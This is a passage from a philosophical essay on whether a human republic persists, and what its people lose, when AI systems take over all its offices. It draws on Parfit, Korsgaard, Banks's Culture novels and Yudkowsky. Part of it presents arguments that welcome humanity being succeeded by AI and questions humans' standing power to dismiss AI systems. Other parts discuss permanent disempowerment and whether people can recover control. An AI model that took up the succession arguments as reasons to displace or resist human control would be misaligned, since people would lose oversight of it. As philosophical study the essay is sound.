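Shahabuddeen distinguishes what someone did to a group's members from what a group is. The majority had to decide what a group is only as far as the crime required, so their judgment is weak support for the simple member view. It shows that ending a group's culture is not genocide under current law, but it does not settle whether the group still exists once its culture is gone. A peaceful, voluntary move to Stage 3 would not be genocide for Lemkin either, because nobody would be carrying out a plan to destroy the nation. But his account implies that a nation has foundations other than the lives of its people, and that it can lose them.

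### The question behind each verdict

These verdicts differ partly because the people who reached them had different purposes. Tainter wanted to explain why cities stopped building, so he looked at political organization. Maya activists want outsiders to stop treating them as the remnants of a dead people, so they point to language and living custom. The judges in the Krstić case could send a man to prison, so they needed a definition he could have known in advance. Baltic governments wanted to refuse debts and register citizens. Aristotle separated what a city owes from whether it is the same city, and these later cases suggest separating territory, guilt and historical explanation in the same way.

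Even people with the same purpose can disagree about whether a state or society has continued. Sweden recognized the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states and handed over gold that they had deposited in Stockholm. The United States refused to do either. Both governments were answering the same practical question, whether Moscow was now entitled to act for Estonia, and they could not both be right in law. Sweden paid compensation after the three countries became independent again. Historians who are all trying to explain a society's past can also disagree about whether it continued. Habermas suggests that they look for breaks in the members' recognition, but this would not settle whether Tikal's upside-down monuments mark one.

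Across these cases, when a recognizable people lived on together and kept some of its traditions, later observers have usually been willing to say that something continued, even if the people lost its government or its whole way of life. They have been less willing to say that the state continued, unless someone had seized it illegally. None of the cases shows what observers would say if the offices continued and the people were gone.

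Stage 3 differs from all of these cases in who takes over. In each case the new officeholders, where there were any, were human, and this affected what happened next. Norman barons had English grandchildren. In the Baltic countries, local people came to fill many of the offices that the Soviet Union had set up. In 1990 and 1991 the republics' Soviet legislatures, by then freely elected, voted to restore independence because local people sat in them. AI officeholders might also side with the humans, but they would have no relatives among them.

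The people who lost power were also, usually, still useful. The Norman lords lived on the rents and labour of English villagers, so their king wanted the villagers and their ploughs counted. Soviet factories in Estonia needed Estonian workers. At Stage 3, the republic's rulers would not need its people in this way.

The Crow come closest to being an exception. The United States wanted them as allies against the Sioux for a few years, but in the long run settlers wanted their land and could farm it without them. The Crow therefore had little to withhold. They kept part of their country by learning American law and sending people to Washington to argue their case, which could work only because they could still persuade officials there.

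## Whether a civilization's survival settles what its people have lost

England survived the Norman Conquest, but thousands of English landholders lost their estates. Whether a civilization persists is a separate question from whether its people have lost something important, and all four combinations of answers are possible.

| | The people lose something important | The people lose nothing important |
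|---|---|---|
| **The civilization persists** | German forces occupy Denmark from 1940 to 1945 | Swedes switch to driving on the right in 1967 |
| **The civilization ends** | Rome destroys Carthage in 146 BC and enslaves the survivors | Two small republics merge after both peoples vote for it, and everyone keeps their home, language and vote |

The merger is an invented example because few real societies have ended so painlessly. Even in this example, some people would miss belonging to a small country, which would move the case one column to the left. Still, it takes a further argument to get from "the republic persists at Stage 3" to "its people have lost nothing", or from "the republic has ended" to "its people have come to harm".

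### Parfit on persons and nations

The English philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished between whether a person survives and whether what matters is preserved. Someone facing a dangerous operation usually wants to know whether the patient who wakes up will be the same person. Parfit argued that what matters is that somebody wakes up with the right connections of memory, character and intention to the patient who went to sleep, whether or not they are the same person.

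Derek Parfit's best-known argument imagines a patient who divides. Surgeons move each half of her brain into a new body, and each half carries all her memories. If only one transplant worked, she would survive. If both work, two people wake up, and she can't be both of them, because one person can't be two people. But the success of one transplant takes nothing away from the other, so each person still has everything that would have counted as survival if the other had died. What matters in survival can therefore be present without identity.

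A republic could divide in the same way. Half its people sail to an eastern island and half to a western one, and each fleet takes half the judges and a copy of the laws. If the eastern fleet alone had arrived, everyone would say the republic had survived on the eastern island. When both arrive, neither island has the better claim to be the republic, but the eastern islanders lose nothing by the western fleet's safe arrival.

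Parfit (1973) wrote in *Later selves and moral principles* that a nation's survival just involves certain continuities, such as those of a people and a political system. He thought people found this view easier to accept for nations than for themselves. The Norman Conquest weakened these continuities, so it may be unclear whether the nation survived. But once we know how far each continuity weakened, he wrote, "There is nothing left to know." Similarly, two people are either relatives or not, yet some relatives are closer than others, and a family tree contains all the facts about how they are related.

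Parfit (1982) listed four kinds of continuity for nations: demographic, territorial, cultural and political. At Stage 3 the republic has the same people on the same land. Its political continuity is complete if we judge by its offices, but badly broken if we judge by who rules. Its cultural continuity depends on how its people live. On Parfit's view, once we know all this, there is no further fact about whether the republic "really" survived.

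He also distinguished direct connections from chains of them. An old man may remember nothing of a day when he was eight, although on every day since then he remembered the day before. A child born a century into Stage 3 could have learned the republic's customs from people who learned them from former jurors. The chain would be unbroken even though there might be few direct connections. When connections get weak enough, we sometimes divide a history into successive nations, such as Anglo-Saxon and medieval England. Someone might divide the republic's history at Stage 3 without claiming that anything ended on a particular day.

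Parfit's claim is in one way easier to accept for societies than for persons, because hardly anybody believes that a country has a soul that must either survive whole or perish. But it also settles less. Parfit thought that psychological connections are what matter for persons, and he dismissed the continuity of the body as morally trivial. There is no agreed account of what matters for societies. Defenders of the role, member, participation and recognition views will each choose a different continuity as the one worth caring about, and their disagreement would then be about value rather than identity.

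It also matters who would bear the loss. Unlike a patient, a republic can't dread its own future; only its people can. Parfit claims in *The unimportance of identity* that a nation's existence just consists in the existence of a group of people on some territory. If he is right, we should look for any loss at Stage 3 in the lives of those people, separately or together.

### A people that can act

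The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks Parfit chose the wrong comparison. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, she accepts for the sake of argument that no deep fact makes someone the same person from year to year, but argues that people still have practical reasons to treat themselves as one person. The two halves of a brain share a body, so they have to agree on what to do. If they sent opposite orders to the legs, neither would get anywhere. Most of what people care about, such as a career or a friendship, also takes years, and nobody can pursue it without counting on a future self to carry on.

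Korsgaard therefore compares a person with a state. For her, a nation is a group with a shared history and traditions, while a state exists only where citizens have "constituted themselves into a single agent" by adopting a way to settle conflicts, make decisions and plan for the future together. People who share a territory need to do this for much the same reason as the halves of a brain do.

At Stage 3 the million people still share a territory, but they no longer need to agree on anything, because AI systems settle their conflicts and make their plans. In Korsgaard's sense, the nation could thrive even though its people had stopped acting as one. She does allow a state to give authority to "certain citizens or bodies", so a people who regarded the AI legislature's decisions as their own might still count as a state. But they would have no part in revising the arrangement. Children everywhere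 inherit a procedure they didn't choose, but in a self-governing country they can help change it as adults.

Her account includes a possible loss that isn't on Parfit's list of continuities. A million people who could once do things together, such as end a war or rewrite their divorce law, can now only have them done for them. How bad that is depends on what they get in return and on what happens to the things they used to do.

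### Handing civilization on to AI

Some writers welcome AI taking over. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in his book *Robot* (1999), called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children" and thought we should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He expected humans to remain for a time, and suggested taxing automated industries to fund pensions and lowering the retirement age until nearly everyone qualified. That would be very close to Stage 3.

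Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped develop reinforcement learning (training software by reward), argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that people should "embrace and prepare for" being succeeded by AI rather than resist it. He asked why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient. Parfit (2017) was also hopeful, writing that our "descendants or successors" might spread through the galaxy and that "supra-humans" might achieve goods we can't yet imagine. He was discussing how humanity could survive the next few centuries, and the passage doesn't mention AI, so it only partly supports Moravec and Sutton.

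Their case is better than it may sound, because people already care about things that will go on without them. A doctor who has spent thirty years on a disease wants it cured, and if an AI system cures it, she has what she was working for. Farmers are usually glad when a daughter runs the farm better than they did. And if Parfit is right about identity, "but they won't be us" is not by itself an objection. Others could continue and improve what is good about a civilization, such as its knowledge, its music or the fairness of its courts.

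But this argument is about what is valuable in a civilization, and its people could lose something that the civilization keeps. A violinist who gives up her seat to a better player may enjoy the concert more from the audience, but she no longer plays in it. Sutton could reply that she ought to care more about the music than about her seat. Perhaps she should, but she would still have lost something, even if the loss was worth bearing.

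The argument is also stronger at Stage 3 than in the reverse case, where no humans are left. Music needs somebody to hear it, and at Stage 3 a million people can, whatever is true of AI experience. In the reverse case, a concert's value depends on whether the AI audience experiences anything. People who are unsure about that have a strong reason to prefer Stage 3, even though the two republics fill their posts in the same way.

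### Living well in the Culture

The fullest picture of people living happily under AI comes from fiction. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks's Culture novels describe a civilization of some thirty trillion people whose ships and habitats are run by vastly intelligent AIs called Minds. According to Banks's *A few notes on The Culture*, its humans are free from hunger and disease, normally live for three and a half to four centuries, and do work that is indistinguishable from play. They are unnecessary on board a starship, where their status is "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (Jacobs, 2009) reports that when CNN asked Banks whether he would like to live in the Culture, he called it "my secular heaven".

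The Culture is not quite at Stage 3, since anyone may propose a ballot on any issue and each citizen, human or machine, has one vote. But machines usually carry out the results, and the humans involved are more like liaison officers than executives. The philosopher Joseph Heath goes further in *Why the Culture Wins* (2017), saying that the Minds make all the important decisions.

Someone could argue that the people of the republic have lost little. Only 1,000 of the million held ruling posts at Stage 2. Each of the others had one vote among hundreds of thousands and might never have decided an election. Many of the jobs were dull, and people did them for the money. In exchange, they get health, leisure and courts that decide a case within a day. They can still play the violin, coach a football team or argue about politics. Most people in history had no more say in government than the people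 of the republic have now, and far less comfort.

The argument is weakest where it moves from what each person loses to what they all lose together. A million voters can remove a government, though one voter almost never does, and they lose that power even if none of them had much of it individually. Similarly, railway workers would lose a great deal if they lost the right to strike, even though a single striker can't close a railway. So each person's loss may be tiny while the people's loss is large, and a resident who looks only at her own life would miss the larger loss.

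Banks did not think comfort was enough. He wrote that the Culture's humans would find it "a slightly empty existence" merely to enjoy themselves. They therefore take pride in Contact, the part of the Culture that deals with less fortunate civilizations, because its good works let them feel useful indirectly. This is a novelist's guess about imaginary people and not evidence of how real people would feel. It is notable mainly because Banks admired the Culture.

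### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, thinks the Culture's good works can't fill this gap. In *Amputation of Destiny*, he compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books. Four children seem to defeat the White Witch, but Aslan raises the army and wins the war. In the Culture, anyone who wants something asks a Mind, which provides it. The games people play are intricate but have no lasting consequences. The Minds don't need the humans, yet "the humans need to be needed", and giving them small roles that a Mind could perform better in an instant won't satisfy that need.

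Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine the same wealth, health and long life with no Minds around to take over "the role of main character". Anyone who would prefer that world thinks the Minds take something away, even if what they provide is worth more. If the wealth could not exist without the Minds, he argues, the loss is worth accepting but is still a loss. He would like people to grow gradually into Minds themselves and decide what kind of galaxy to make, so he does not oppose greater intelligence as such.

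Defenders of the Culture can point out that, according to Banks, nothing there is compulsory and some people have their personalities transcribed into AIs, so those who want to become something more can try. One reader replied to Yudkowsky that humans do need the Minds, because ambitious people have wrecked every earlier civilization and only something stronger can stop them. If so, people would need a guardian, but it could prevent coups without also running the farms and writing the laws.

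The same reader argued from economics that humans would still have something to contribute. Another reader's numbers help to test this. Suppose that in a year a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets, and a human can make one of either. A widget costs the Mind two gadgets and costs the human only one, so it pays for the human to make widgets and the Mind to concentrate on gadgets. But if the materials that support a human could build a second Mind instead, the comparison changes:

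- A human and a Mind can make 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets.
- Two Minds can make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets.

At Stage 3 the republic supports its people whether or not they work, so using their spare time takes no extra resources. Their work adds one widget in 501, or about 0.2% of output. That makes it economically worthwhile, but it probably wouldn't satisfy someone who wants to be needed.

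Heath finds a different complaint in *Consider Phlebas*, the first Culture novel. Its hero, Horza, fights against the Culture and says its people have surrendered their humanity to machines. On Heath's reading, his real complaint is that their lives lack seriousness. Societies normally prize what their institutions require, so a society under constant attack honours courage and an industrial one honours punctuality. Once machines do whatever is required, life turns into a game in which virtues are a matter of taste.

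Not all of life would become a game, however. A woman at Stage 3 whose son is addicted to gambling, or whose marriage is failing, isn't playing one. Horza's choice is also a warning, since he finds the seriousness he admires in a religious empire bent on conquest. The complaint is more convincing about public life. The Crow had to work out what courage could mean after the buffalo had gone, and people at Stage 3 might have to do the same for public spirit.

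### Being able to take the roles back

The comparison so far leaves open whether the people of the republic could change their minds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have no realistic way to regain their influence, so depending on AI or delegating decisions for a time isn't enough.

The paper uses *H* for how much effective influence people have now, from 0 (none) to 1 (a great deal). *Q* is the probability that they avoid losing it permanently, given that some process such as the transfer of posts is under way, so the probability of permanent loss is 1 − *Q*. The paper assigns no values to either, but invented ones show the difference. If *H* is 0.1 in two republics, and *Q* is 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, their people have the same influence today, but the chance of permanent loss is 10% in the first and 90% in the second.

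What people have lost also depends on how they could regain their roles. Suppose the republic's law required AI systems to give the posts back within a year if 600,000 people signed a petition, and the systems would reliably obey. The paper describes meaningful agency as a practical ability to shape objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements, without having to supervise everything. By that standard, these people would have kept the final say, much like a landlord who employs a manager. If they had no such right but might one day persuade the AI systems to step aside, they would have lost their influence, though they might recover it.

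A legal right alone might not be enough. After sixty years at Stage 3, no living person would have tried a case or run a hospital. If 600,000 people then signed the petition, the republic would need several hundred thousand competent people within a year. To keep the right usable, it would have to continue training human judges and surgeons it might never need, much as countries maintain reserve soldiers. But it would also be a mistake to assume too quickly that a loss is permanent. According to the paper, failing to recover by a particular date doesn't prove this. Proving it requires an explanation of why no realistic route back remains.

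Recoverability matters even to someone who cares only about comfort, because comfort at Stage 3 depends on AI systems continuing to govern well. Suppose there is a 1% chance in each decade that they stop doing so. Over a century the chance is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

or nearly 10%. People who could take the posts back would face some bad years. People who couldn't would have no remedy. Those who think that a people should direct its own future will care about recoverability more directly, since a people that could resume control every year and chooses not to is still, in a sense, directing it. Sutton's question tells against the petition, however. If the AI systems are members with interests of their own, a standing power to dismiss them all is a power that humans hold over fellow members.

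A later generation might also want to give the right up. Parfit imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who plans to give the land he will inherit to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke and makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he asks. When he does ask, in middle age, she may feel that she owes her promise to the young man she married and that this older man can't release her from it.

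The founders of the republic could similarly instruct the AI systems never to let the petition lapse, even if every resident begged them to. Three generations later the residents do beg, because reserve judges are expensive and nobody can imagine wanting them. Parfit's case requires us to think of one man as two successive selves, which many people find hard to accept, but the founders and the residents are different people. That makes it easier to see why others can't simply withdraw the founders' wish. It also weakens the founders' claim, because they are binding people other than themselves. The best reason to keep the petition is that residents not yet born might want it and could not get it back if it lapsed.

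What a people has lost does not depend on whether its civilization persists. Lawyers generally regard the Poland of 1918 as a new state, yet Poles recovered self-government in it after more than a century without it. On the role view, a republic would persist without a break even if its people could never take their posts back.

### What people could still disagree about

Three residents of the republic could agree on every fact about Stage 3, and agree that the republic persists, but still disagree about what its people have lost. A retired judge says they have lost the power to make their own laws. Her brother says they have only given up time in meetings, and have gained twenty healthy years. An engineer says the courts are fairer than ever, which was the point of having them. If a philosopher then convinced all three that the republic had ended after all, none of them would need to change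 their view of what the people had lost or gained.

Part of their disagreement is about what a good life is. Summarizing the argument against Parfit, Korsgaard writes that utilitarians emphasize the passive side of human nature and are concerned with what happens to people, while Kantians like herself think of people mainly as agents. The brother is counting what happens to the residents and the judge is counting what they do, so more information about health or court delays will not make them agree.

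The judge and her brother could also agree that something has been lost but disagree about whether the gains make up for it. Someone who emigrates to escape poverty may be much better off and still have lost her home town. If the judge means only that something valuable has gone, her brother can agree and still think people are better off. They would still disagree only if she thought that no amount of comfort could make up for the loss. KunYuan, the founder of an AI company in Singapore, seems to think something like this. In an essay translated and edited with the help of AI, KunYuan describes a future of "subjecthood death", in which people are alive and institutions run smoothly but nobody forms judgments or takes responsibility any more. The phrase fits a population that has stopped thinking for itself better than it fits the judge, who has firm opinions but no power to act on them.

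Persistence matters to people who care about the republic for its own sake. The judge may want the country her parents built to outlive her, as some people want their family name to continue. Parfit gives her a reason to ask what she is hoping for, but no reason to stop caring. If she hopes people will keep speaking the language and arguing about the laws, she can find out whether they do. If she knows all that and still worries about whether it is *really* the same republic, he would say she is worrying about a word. Her bonds may still depend on that word, even if it shouldn't affect her grief, because courts and creditors have to decide whether to call it the same republic.

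The hardest disagreement is about children born at Stage 3, who never had a post or a vote. Strictly speaking, nobody can lose what she never had. But a woman whose grandparents spoke a language she never learned may say that her family has lost it, and people understand her. She is talking about one family that had the language and now does not. Similarly, to say that the people of the republic have lost their self-government after 150 years, we have to think of them as one people throughout. Anyone who denies that they are one people can still say that the children lack something valuable, and may think the lack is just as serious as a loss, but would have to explain why it is bad for the children without appealing to what their ancestors had.
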